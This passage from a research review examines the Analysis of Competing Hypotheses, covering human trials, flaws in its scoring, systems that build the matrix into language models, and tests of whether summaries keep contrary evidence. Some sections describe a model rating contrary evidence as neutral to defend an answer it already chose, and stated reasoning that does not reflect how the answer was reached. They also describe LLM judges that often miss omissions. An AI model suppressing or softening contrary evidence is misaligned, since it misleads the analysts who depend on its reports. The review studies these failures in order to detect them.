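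Each case also had a second version in which the two hypotheses swapped places. Judgments of the two versions differed by 0.22 on average with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to claims from sources they thought were as likely to be wrong as right. These claims should have had no effect, but in the matrix they had about 32% of the effect of claims from sources the participants thought were certainly right.

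Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 experiment by Martha Whitesmith, who tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. Participants worked on a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many people showed confirmation bias, or on how many were swayed by the order of the evidence. The groups were fairly small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The possibility of deception influenced participants' judgments of credibility more than any other factor, which resembles the CIA analysts' "cover story" reasoning about the aluminium tubes.

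The layout of the matrix may be a problem. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, showed 161 people at a British university the same evidence in one of three forms. Most people who saw an ACH matrix or plain text chose the answer that indicates reliance on supporting evidence alone, but most who saw a matrix with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns did not. The researchers had filled in the cells beforehand, so the result concerns only how people read a matrix.

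The same paper includes the study of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets. Most of them weighed evidence on both sides, and 98% of that group changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Nine participants counted only contrary evidence, as ACH recommends, and only a third of them changed their answer. Nine people are too few to establish that the rule makes analysts insensitive to credibility, but the result does not support the rule either.

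The paper also describes a trial with 191 law students, who read a case that pointed to a suspect's guilt and then chose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect, and so did students who had only read about cognitive bias. The groups did not differ in how likely they thought it was that the suspect was guilty, and only about a third of the trained students reported using the matrix.

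*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found seven articles describing six experiments on ACH. It concludes that the method as a whole improves judgments little or not at all and may make them worse, though some parts of it might help.

### Why the scoring can go wrong

The scoring rule leaves out *prior probabilities* (how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in) and reduces each item of evidence to a few coarse marks. The figures from the British trial are enough to calculate how much each omission matters. In the last column below, a characteristic gives a tribe −2 if only 10% of its members match the captive on it, −1 if 25% do, and 0 if 40% or more do.

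| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability if all tribes were the same size | ACH total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% | −7 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% | −7 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% | −7 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% | −7 |

An analyst who judged the characteristics perfectly but ignored the size of the tribes would choose the Acanda, the least likely of the four. Applying this marking scheme and the counting rule correctly would produce a four-way tie. In the trial, 20 of the 25 ACH users ranked at least two tribes as equally likely, compared with 3 of the 16 other analysts who ranked all four.

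Coarse marks also explain the wrong answer in the warehouse case. Balancing one report at 20 to 1 takes between 16 and 17 reports at 1.2 to 1, but a mark of −2 counts only twice as much as a mark of −1. The software that Karvetski and Mandel imitated uses a wider range, from −4 for a very inconsistent item of high credibility and relevance to −0.5 for an inconsistent item of low credibility and relevance. Even with those marks, H1 would total −4 and H2 −4.5, so the electrical fault would still win.

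Analysts who agree about the evidence can reach opposite conclusions if they score it differently. Mandel and colleagues imagine five items that count mildly against hypothesis A and three that count more strongly against B. Every analyst gives A −5. An analyst who uses −2 freely gives B −6 and prefers A, while one who reserves −2 for extreme cases gives B −3 and prefers B. (The paper reverses these two results.) ACH also doesn't define "consistent". Some analysts may take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and others the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

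Ignoring supporting evidence also discards information. Suppose ten independent findings were each certain to appear after arson and had an even chance of appearing after an electrical fault. None is inconsistent with either hypothesis, so both would score zero, yet together they favour arson by 1,024 to 1. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but analysts usually deal with particular cases, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, and a single report seldom refutes such a claim.

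The matrix also gives every item its own row, whether or not the items are independent. If all nine weak reports repeat one electrician's remark, the remark counts nine times. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as separate. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

### What defenders say

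Heuer recommended ACH partly because it leaves an audit trail, which is useful on controversial questions. A colleague can see exactly which mark in a matrix to dispute, and this is harder with a paragraph of confident prose. That advantage doesn't depend on ACH making the first analyst more accurate, but it does require the matrix to record how the analyst actually reached the conclusion. In the British trial, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices.

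ACH might also help by making analysts think of more hypotheses, which could matter more than the scoring. The main trials could not detect this because the researchers supplied all the hypotheses. In the trials with junior engineers, ACH did not consistently increase the number of hypotheses participants thought of. Supporters also expect the matrix to help groups discuss their disagreements, but the study of student groups had no comparison group without ACH, so it can't show whether the matrix helps.

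Another reply is that the participants applied the method badly. This is true of the British trial, which measured the effect of a half-day course more than that of Heuer's rule. However, the analysts' main departure was to include supporting evidence, which the objections above suggest was an improvement. Agencies depart from the method too. One British defence manual tells analysts to score how likely each item would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up all the scores. Army intelligence officers in a 2007 study resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions, and a method that people won't follow is of limited use to an agency, even if it would work when followed.

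Defenders also object that the trial problems were unrealistically neat. Mandel and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with clear evidence, they see no reason to expect it to help with unclear evidence. That doesn't quite follow, because the matrix is supposed to help people keep track of more material than they can remember, and 12 characteristics with exact percentages barely test that. The USS Iowa file was a better test, and only novices benefited there.

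### Correcting and averaging judgments

Mandel and colleagues did make the British analysts' estimates more accurate by adjusting them afterwards. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, so the researchers replaced them with the closest set that did. For example, estimates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, and taking 5 points off each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

This reduced the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. It also removed nearly all of the difference between the two groups, so the ACH group's larger error came mainly from estimates that were too high overall. Simply dividing each estimate by the analyst's total worked slightly better, with an error of 0.13.

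The researchers then averaged the corrected estimates of all 50 analysts, which cut the error to 0.09, 61% below the original. Most of the benefit came from averaging just two or three people's estimates. Giving more weight to analysts whose numbers were more coherent did not improve on a plain average.

These gains do not all reflect better judgment. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of about 0.13, lower than the typical analyst's even after the first correction. Averaging random numbers reduced their error about as much as averaging the analysts' estimates did, because it pulled the numbers towards 25%. But averaging the analysts' estimates also made their ranking of the tribes more accurate, which averaging random numbers did not. The analysts evidently had some real information that individual errors had obscured.

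Agencies could apply these corrections without changing how analysts work, but they would still need numerical estimates from people who had seen the relevant evidence. If all 50 analysts had read summaries that left out the same characteristic, averaging their estimates would not have made up for the omission.

### What to expect from a model

That limit applies even more directly to a matrix that a language model fills in. If the assistant never found the laboratory report on the warehouse, or dropped it from a summary, its matrix will have nine rows and no evidence against the electrical fault. The layout may make the analysis look thorough, but readers can't tell from it that a row is missing.

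Even with all the evidence, an assistant still has to choose the matrix's marks and use them to reach a conclusion. The British analysts who used ACH became better at recognizing useful evidence but did not reach better conclusions. GPT-5-mini had a similar weakness in the invented-word puzzles. Asking for a matrix might therefore produce sensible marks without changing the conclusion.

A model may well follow the eight steps more closely than analysts do after a half-day course, so we can't predict exactly how it will perform from the human trials. But a model that applied the counting rule correctly would still produce the four-way tie between the tribes and could choose the wrong cause for the fire. Anyone who asks a model for a matrix would do better to also ask for likelihood ratios and prior odds, and to check the rows against the original file.

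## The competing-hypotheses matrix built into language models

The simplest way developers have built ACH into language models is with a single prompt that asks for the hypotheses, evidence, matrix and conclusion at once. Other systems make a separate request for each cell, assign an advocate to each hypothesis, or keep a register that links every change of belief to an item of evidence. These designs differ mainly in how easily a model can choose an answer first and then fill in the rest to match.

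### One prompt for the whole matrix

What a language model has already written influences what it writes next. If it names an electrical fault as the likely cause of the warehouse fire and then draws a matrix, that answer is already in its context when it chooses each mark. The model could protect the answer with a single mark, by rating the petrol report neutral on the grounds that the warehouse may have stored fuel. No evidence would then count against an electrical fault.

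Asking for the matrix before the conclusion helps only if the model has not already settled on an answer. It may have done so because the request reveals which answer the user favours, or because it recalls a similar case from its training. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues as a warning that a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer. A matrix that agrees with the model's conclusion is therefore weak evidence that the model used the matrix to reach it. When analysts in the British trial reached conclusions that contradicted their own matrices, the mismatch exposed the problem, but a model that justifies its answer afterwards may leave no mismatch.

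*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, a set of online notes on the technique, calls any single-prompt version a known failure mode, because writing the hypotheses primes the model before it evaluates the evidence. This is plausible, but the notes describe no test of it. Their example about the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo shows that a conclusion can follow only loosely from a matrix. The "cult" and "terrorist group" hypotheses tie at −1 in the table, yet the text below names the terrorist group as the most consistent with the evidence.

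### One request per cell

The same notes describe a program by Scott Roberts that splits the work into steps. The model generates the hypotheses in one request, then evidence for and against each in further requests. It then scores each pairing of a hypothesis with an item of evidence from −5 to +5, and ordinary code adds up the scores. An analyst adds missing evidence, adjusts the scores and makes the final decision. In ACH-Grounding, a similar open-source program on GitHub, the model only fills in the cells of the matrix, and ordinary code ranks the hypotheses.

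The similarity of the two programs shows only that two programmers liked the same design, though the notes treat it as empirical evidence that the approach works. The design does have an advantage for anyone worried about suppression, because a program can leave the user's opinion and all the other cells out of each request, so the model has no overall conclusion to defend. The code also adds up every cell, including ones that a model writing a paragraph might have left out.

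Separate requests have drawbacks too. According to the notes, the amount of text that ACH-Grounding processes grows with the square of the total number of hypotheses and items. Going from 10 items and 2 hypotheses to 100 items and 5 hypotheses would multiply it by about 77. Heuer also told analysts to work along the rows so that they could compare how well an item fits each hypothesis, and a model that sees one cell at a time can't do this. It might reasonably answer yes if asked only whether old wiring is consistent with arson. One request per row would allow the comparison while still hiding the rest of the matrix from the model.

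A model that fills in single cells well may still get the total wrong. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) includes a small test of single ratings from the summer of 2024. The researchers took statements from the official report on the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, along with hypotheses that the aircraft was attacking or was a commercial flight. They asked ChatGPT 4 ten times how consistent the statements in each pair were and took the median. They compared the results with ratings that the philosopher Paul Thagard had set by hand in 1992, and called the model's performance superhuman.

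That is a large claim to base on one case and one human rater. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025), which covers the same comparison, adds that Thagard had recognized some pairs as consistent but treated them as inconsistent for technical reasons, so those ratings were not simple mistakes. The test still suggests that even a 2024 model could judge whether two statements fit together. Likelihood ratios are harder to judge, because finding petrol can be consistent with an electrical fault in a building that stores fuel and still be 20 times as likely after arson.

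If the cells held likelihood ratios, the evidence would also be easy to add up correctly. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio is its *weight of evidence*, and the weights of independent items add up. In decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm), a ratio of 1.2 to 1 weighs 0.8 and a ratio of 20 to 1 weighs 13. The nine weak reports together weigh 7.1 decibans in favour of an electrical fault, and the laboratory report weighs 13 in favour of arson. Arson leads by 5.9 decibans, or odds of about 3.9 to 1, the same answer that Bayes' rule gives.

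*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests whether models' beliefs add up in this way. The researchers took a clear supporting result and created an opposing result of equal size. In one gene activity dataset, for example, they reversed the direction of the effect but kept its statistical significance the same. They showed a model each result alone and then both together, and measured how far its response to the pair was from the sum of its two separate responses. GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to additivity. However, the classifier that gave the most accurate probabilities in the main tests departed further from additivity than either frontier model. Additivity is useful in a matrix, but it doesn't guarantee good judgments in the cells.

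### The warehouse reports in EMR-ACH

Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, a draft from May 2026, describe a more elaborate version of the cell-by-cell design. Their system, EMR-ACH, predicts events from news articles. The model first writes a list of indicators, observable signs that would help to distinguish one hypothesis from another, such as military exercises along a shared border. It rates how strongly each indicator implies each hypothesis, using five phrases from "strongly implies" to "strongly disconfirms", and the system converts the phrases into numbers. The system then retrieves ten articles, and the model rates how clearly each indicator appears in each article. Ordinary code calculates a score for every hypothesis h and picks the highest:

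Score(h) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dⱼ × Aᵢⱼ × Iⱼₕ

- Aᵢⱼ is how clearly indicator j appears in article i, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present).
- Iⱼₕ is how strongly indicator j implies hypothesis h, from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for).
- dⱼ is the indicator's diagnosticity weight, the variance of its marks across the hypotheses. An indicator with the same mark for every hypothesis has a weight of 0.
- The two sums run over all the articles and all the indicators.

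Unlike Heuer's rule, the formula counts supporting as well as contrary evidence. It also deals directly with diagnosticity, which the simple matrix handled badly in the warehouse case.

We can apply it to the ten warehouse reports by treating each one as an article that fully contains one indicator of its own. The draft gives the range of the marks but not their exact values, so we assume that a weak mark is 0.5 and a strong one is 1. Each weak report has marks of 0.5 for an electrical fault (H1) and −0.5 for arson (H2), with a variance of 0.25. The laboratory report has marks of −1 and 1, with a variance of 1.

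| Evidence | Weight (d) | Mark for H1 (I) | Added to H1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine weak reports | 0.25 each | 0.5 each | 9 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.125 |
| Laboratory report of petrol | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | | 0.125 |

Arson scores −0.125, so EMR-ACH chooses the electrical fault, although Bayes' rule gives that hypothesis a probability of only 0.21.

The diagnosticity weight helps, because the laboratory report counts as much as eight weak reports with it and only two without it. But the right number is between 16 and 17. The outcome also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the weak mark were 0.48 instead of 0.5, the nine weak reports would add 0.995, and arson would narrowly win.

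Like the simple matrix, the formula leaves out prior probabilities and counts a repeated remark once for every article that contains it. It also adds nothing for an indicator that appears in no article. If arsonists usually had to force a door, the lack of any report of a forced door would be evidence against arson, but it would not affect the score.

EMR-ACH's accuracy is still unknown. The draft marks all its accuracy figures as pending, yet its conclusion states that structured reasoning outperforms free-form reasoning on three sets of questions. No later version with results appears to be public. The draft also cites Dhami and colleagues' 2019 study as showing that ACH reduces bias when people apply it rigorously, but participants who used ACH in that study chose the right tribe about as often as those who didn't.

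The planned test has its own flaw. The researchers sort questions by whether the outcome continued a recent pattern ("comply") or broke it ("surprise"), and intend to base their main results on the "surprise" questions. Those questions are a sensible place to look for neglected evidence, but when "comply" and "surprise" are the only possible answers, the correct answer to all of them is "surprise". A program that always answered "surprise" would score 100% on them, and readers could detect this only from the separate results for the other questions.

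### An advocate for each hypothesis

In an optional version of EMR-ACH, a separate copy of the model argues for each hypothesis. Each copy reads the retrieved articles and writes an argument that cites the three most relevant. It may also rebut the strongest competing hypothesis. Another copy, the judge, reads all the arguments and picks a winner.

This could protect contrary evidence better than a matrix does. An item that counts against the favoured hypothesis usually supports a rival, so the rival's advocate has a reason to find it and put it first. In the warehouse case, the advocate for arson would surely cite the petrol. The limit of three articles would also prevent the other advocate from winning by citing many weak reports.

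The same limit could exclude an important fourth article. An item that fits none of the listed hypotheses has no advocate, though it may be the best sign that the list is incomplete. The judge's choice also replaces the matrix score, so the matrix no longer explains the system's answer, and an analyst who checks the marks is checking a calculation that the judge may have overruled.

The full system makes about 90 requests to the model for each question, which costs an estimated three cents with the small model the researchers chose. The draft has no results for this version either. The nearest evidence comes from Tsegai and colleagues' successful system for security alerts. That system challenged proposed decisions but could also collect more data, so the challenges may not fully explain its success.

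Aperstein and colleagues also mention AgentCDM, a 2025 system that uses reasoning inspired by ACH to train a model to combine conflicting answers from several other models. Because AgentCDM starts from those answers, comparing them more carefully would not recover the laboratory report if all the models had overlooked it.

### A register of beliefs

In the remaining design, the system keeps a running record of hypotheses and evidence. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, tested on three collections of 41 to 111 reports created to train intelligence analysts. The system attached each new report to a related hypothesis in a tree. It then wrote its account of the plot from the largest tree only, so it could discard a contrary line of inquiry just because few reports supported it. The researchers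 found the models of the time, such as GPT-4, inadequate for the task.

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a stricter register called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An agent enters each hypothesis with an initial probability. It can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence, marking it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and explaining the change. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or higher, and refuted only at 0.2 or lower. It can shelve a hypothesis it can't test further, but must give a reason. The register never deletes or overwrites an entry.

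The agent chooses the new probability itself, so the protocol does not stop it from underrating an item, but the record makes the underrating measurable. Suppose an agent investigating the warehouse fire puts the probability of an electrical fault at 0.84, then attaches the petrol report and lowers the figure to 0.75. The odds fall from 5.16 to 3, so the agent has treated the report as 1.7 to 1 evidence instead of 20 to 1. An analyst could see this from the two probabilities without reading the agent's reasoning.

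Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a simulation would favour and why. In one case the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after tests. It replaced the explanation with a refined version at 0.58, then lowered that to 0.18 when it also failed. They also compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent that used the same model, GPT-5.5, running each three times. Tests made up 83% of the planning agent's classified steps, and none of those steps updated a belief. With the protocol, a belief update followed 78% of the steps in which the agent recorded evidence.

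The contrast is partly a result of how the researchers counted. They automatically counted an update when an agent attached evidence through the protocol's tool and the probability changed. The planning agent had no such tool, so its updates counted only if it described them in its text and another model recognized them. The comparison shows that the protocol produces a record that a person can audit. Because the researchers did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' answers, the comparison doesn't show that agents using the protocol reach more accurate conclusions.

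The records also give some reason for concern. No hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 was overturned. The researchers acknowledge that the agent may have given high starting values only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. When the agent merged earlier hypotheses into a new one, the average starting probability was 0.81, already above the threshold for declaring it supported. The agent also certifies its own evidence as trustworthy, and the register omits any evidence the agent doesn't enter. In one clear case of evidence non-uptake, the older model GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but attached none of the results.

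Yu and colleagues did measure accuracy. Their system, EpiCompass, marks every pairing of a hypothesis with an experiment as "support", "conflict" or "neutral", which amounts to an ACH matrix that grows as hypotheses and experiments are added. The model uses these marks to revise its confidence in each hypothesis. Before accepting a final answer, the system shows the model the full record and lets it reconsider. The table gives results on NewtonBench, in which agents run experiments to discover altered versions of physical laws. ReAct is the basic agent, without the added record or checks.

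| Model | ReAct | Best other method | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 53.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 67.0% | 72.1% |

With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, agents were also less likely to recognize evidence against a belief and then fail to revise it. This happened in 9.5% of runs (about 23 of 243), compared with 15.7% (about 38) under ReAct. Of the results on these designs, this comes closest to showing that a matrix helps a model act on contrary evidence.

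EpiCompass's results don't come from the marks alone, because it also generates four candidate hypotheses at a time and includes the final check. Removing only the belief updates lowered accuracy from 60.9% to 57.7% on NewtonBench and from 79.0% to 67.9% on a set of enzyme problems, but raised it from 78.4% to 82.4% on the simplest group of NewtonBench problems.

These tasks also differ from an analyst's file in how hypotheses are tested. A hypothesis about a physical law is a formula, so the system can run it on every past experiment and check whether the predictions match. No formula connects "the fire was arson" to a report of flickering lights, so the analyst has to judge whether they are consistent. The marks in an intelligence matrix are judgments of this kind, and a model can skew a judgment to fit its answer much more easily than it can a calculation.

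### A matrix shared with the analyst

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the decisions to the analyst. The system extracts claims, evidence, assumptions and objections from a set of documents and links each to its source. When an analyst enters competing claims, the model retrieves relevant items and marks whether each supports, attacks or is neutral towards each claim. The resulting matrix lists the most diagnostic items first. The analyst can change any mark or set an item aside to see what depends on it, and the system flags earlier conclusions that no longer match the matrix.

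The researchers illustrate this with two opposing judgments, that the United States can or cannot close a gap in its supply of rare-earth magnets within five years. Most of the evidence the system retrieved from five public assessments of the supply chain described conditions that both judgments share, such as reliance on China and limited domestic production. Neither judgment had good support, so the imagined analyst recorded what would settle the question, mainly whether new processing and manufacturing capacity grows fast enough. An ordinary summary of the same documents might have listed the weaknesses and possible remedies without showing that they barely distinguish the two forecasts.

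Another of the paper's scenarios shows how a simple count of evidence can mislead. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an immunotherapy, and finds 16 items in favour and 4 against. Twelve of the 16 come from studies in mice. In a large clinical trial, tumours responded in 27.7% of patients who received both drugs and in 36.0% of those who received the immunotherapy alone. The tool lets the researcher sort the items by source and see that the favourable majority is weak evidence of a benefit to patients.

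GroundWork could still lose a contrary item before the analyst sees it. It leaves neutral items out of the matrix, so if the model wrongly marked the petrol report as neutral, the report would not appear. The extraction step is another weak point because a small model, Qwen 2.5 14B, performed it in the scenarios. Any passage it missed would never become a row in the matrix.

The researchers evaluated GroundWork through guided demonstrations for four professionals. They liked being able to trace each item to its source, but pointed out that whether an item is support or opposition doesn't determine how much weight it should get. For the attorney among them, a recent Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of lower-court decisions. The researchers did not test whether people who use GroundWork overlook less evidence or reach better conclusions.

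### A test of hypothesis quality

The largest published test of structured techniques in language models is HypoArena, from *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It doesn't measure how accurate a conclusion is or how easily a person can audit it.

| System | Source | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| EpiCompass | Yu and colleagues | Accuracy |
| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | Takahara and Mizoguchi | Auditability |
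| GroundWork | Vink and colleagues | Neither; four experts' reactions |
| HypoArena | Zhong and colleagues | Neither; quality of proposed hypotheses |
| EMR-ACH | Aperstein and colleagues | Neither so far; accuracy results pending |

HypoArena's 988 cases come from research papers, company filings, reports on computer failures and official accident investigations. The researchers removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses from what was left, with evidence or a plan for testing them. Each model worked on the cases with and without a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Another model then compared the submissions in pairs, judging each pair twice with the order switched the second time, and the researchers converted the verdicts into chess-style ratings. On a sample of 1,500 comparisons, the ranking of models was close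 to that of human experts.

The techniques' effects varied widely across models. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost almost 60. Nine models gained and six lost. The median change was about 6 points, which is small given that the best and worst models were about 340 points apart without the techniques. Ability alone didn't determine the effect, since some strong models gained slightly and some weak ones lost.

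The techniques' effect depended on the kind of case. In finance, computer failures and accident investigation, they raised a model's rating in 33 of 45 comparisons (15 models in three fields). In biomedicine, machine learning and social science, they did so in only 11 of 45. Models were asked for a single hypothesis in the scientific cases but could give several in the others, so techniques for comparing alternatives may have been less useful in science. This is mildly encouraging for analysts, whose work is closer to the first group.

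But the result can't be credited to ACH in particular, because the models chose which techniques to use and could often combine several. It is also weak evidence about suppression. The judge considered whether hypotheses were grounded in the facts, insightful, well supported, broad in range, distinct from each other and useful. None of these criteria covers whether a submission includes the evidence against its own hypotheses. In the warehouse case, a model could propose both an electrical fault and arson, give good evidence for each, and never mention that the petrol counts heavily against an electrical fault.

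Zhong and colleagues noticed that a structured process can still lose information. In several of the logs they examined, an agent worked out a range of plausible explanations but submitted only a few. They call this *candidate compression* and do not report how often it happened. The judging may not have discouraged it much, since the judge was instructed to reward breadth but also to prefer fewer, well-grounded hypotheses to many loosely grounded ones. An analyst who receives only the final list can't tell which explanations the agent considered and dropped, so the working matrix, including its rejected columns, is worth saving along with the answer.

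## Testing whether contrary evidence survives

A checker can find false statements in a summary by comparing each claim with the sources. To find omissions, the checker has to work out what the summary should have contained, because there is no claim to look up. Any test of suppression has to solve this problem, which also affects the language models that now do much of the checking.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

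*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models notice omissions in notes of medical consultations. AI scribes now draft many such notes from the conversation between doctor and patient. A common safeguard is an *LLM judge*, a second language model that compares the note with the transcript and flags problems.

The researchers had models compare 98 clinicians' notes with the transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. Because the notes couldn't serve as an answer key, the researchers listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and made flawed copies with one planted error each. Of these copies, 293 left out a fact and 202 added or altered one.

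Eight simple judge designs scored the flawed note below its clean version 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. In practice a judge has no clean version for comparison, so false alarms matter too. One design flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones. Changing the wording, taking several votes and searching automatically for a better prompt did not produce a usable detector.

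Two methods that changed the task helped more. In one, a model lists the transcript's facts without seeing the note and grades their importance. It then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if a critical one is missing. In the other, the model lists and checks the facts in response to a single prompt, with room to reason first.

| Method | Constructed notes: omissions flagged | Constructed notes: false alarms | Real notes: omissions flagged | Real notes: false alarms |
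|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The real notes came from commercial scribes. A panel had verified an omission in 87 of them and found no problem in another 174. All three methods flagged more of the real notes than of the constructed ones, probably because a real note lacks several facts and a constructed note lacks only one. Some of the 174 may also contain omissions that the panel didn't count, so the false alarm rates are upper limits. After the researchers reset the threshold for the single prompt, it flagged 32.2% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. Rates from constructed files are therefore useful for comparing methods but are a poor guide to how often a method will work on real files.

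When the judge received the list of facts but still gave one overall score, it ranked the flawed note lower 63% of the time, up from 57%. Checking the facts one by one raised this to 79%. An overall score hides a single missing fact because notes with an omission still contained 92.9% of the listed facts on average, compared with 95.3% for clean notes. Likewise, a summary could cover 95% of the warehouse file and still omit the laboratory report.

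Most of these judges ran without extended reasoning. Allowing it raised one simple judge from 57% to 67% on omissions, so the exact rates depend on the settings. A judge from Google's Gemini family also did much better on additions than on omissions. People may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and other errors.

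### Missing words in answer keys

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar imbalance in a much simpler task. They asked models to correct answer keys that listed the words with a given meaning. They made three copies of each of 240 keys, one with two wrong words added, one with two right words deleted and one left unchanged.

| Model | Wrong additions caught | Deleted words restored | Unsupported words added to each correct key |
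|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model restored more of the missing words, but it also proposed far more words that weren't in the answer keys. The keys came from WordNet, a dictionary database that omits some synonyms, so a few of those words may have been right.

A model can catch a wrong word by judging the words it is given, but it has to think of a deleted word itself to restore it. Showing it the candidates should make this easier, so Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". It caught 94% of the wrong additions and restored 64% of the deletions, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct keys and added words to 54%.

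After subtracting these false alarms, the researchers get a gain of 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for deletions, though the gain for deletions could be due to chance. The correction seems harsh, because a success requires naming the exact word while any edit counts as a false alarm. But the uncorrected figures show the same pattern.

A review that only removes unsupported claims can make a summary more accurate, but it won't restore what the summary left out. An agency could fact-check its assistant's summary of the warehouse fire this way ten times and still not learn about the petrol.

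### Predicting what a summary should contain

Another way to look for omissions is to learn from past summaries what people usually include. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a small model on hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician's summary would cover. For a new patient, their system takes the 100 sentences it ranks as most important, and a language model checks whether the summary covers them. The system reports the uncovered sentences as possible omissions.

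The researchers compared the method with a pipeline in which a language model judged the importance of every sentence. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates from each method for 25 patients, without knowing which method had produced each candidate.

| Method | Candidates reviewed | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmitEHR | 250 | 141 (56%) | 71 (28%) |
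| Language model pipeline | 250 | 83 (33%) | 17 (7%) |

OmitEHR found more omissions that clinicians considered meaningful, but nobody knows how many it missed. Finding out would have required the clinicians to read every record in full, about 580 sentences per patient. The review also included no decoys, such as sentences that the summary already covered, so the clinicians' false alarm rate is unknown. They disagreed on about half of the 141 candidates, which is a reason to define what counts as an important item before a test begins.

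The method learns which findings are important from what clinicians wrote down. If they tended to leave out findings that didn't fit their diagnosis, it could learn to rank that contrary evidence low.

A third approach is to change the source. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) replaced one fact in a meeting transcript and measured how much this lowered the probability a language model assigned to an existing summary. The probability should fall more if the summary contains the fact than if it doesn't. With one replacement per fact, the method ranked a summary that omitted the fact as more suspect than one that included it 71% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers subtracted the effect of merely rewording the fact, the range fell to 59% to 62%, so much of the signal came from wording. An experimenter who controls the assistant can run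 a more direct test by changing the file, asking for a new summary and checking what happens to the item.

### What an output owes its reader

A test also needs a standard for an adequate output, and US intelligence agencies already have one for their analysts. A 2004 law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, to make someone responsible for the objectivity and soundness of finished reports (Belfer Center, 2024). This led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). ODNI established the standards in 2007 and, according to its web page *IC Analytic Standards*, reapproved them in 2015 and 2023.

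ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) says that analytic products should "acknowledge significant supporting and contrary information affecting judgments". This requirement and several others in the directive are easy to apply to an assistant.

| Requirement in ICD 203 | What it would mean for the warehouse fire |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge significant contrary information | Report the petrol |
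| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Name the laboratory and any reason to doubt its samples |
| Assess plausible alternative hypotheses | Discuss arson as well as an electrical fault |
| Identify critical gaps in information | Disclose that the assistant read only six of 40 reports |
| Express probability in set terms | Call a probability of 0.21 "unlikely" |

A single report can change which of the set terms on ODNI's scale applies. Based on all ten reports, an electrical fault is "unlikely" (20% to 45%). If the assistant softens the laboratory report, the term becomes "likely" (55% to 80%), and if the assistant drops the report, it becomes "very likely" (80% to 95%).

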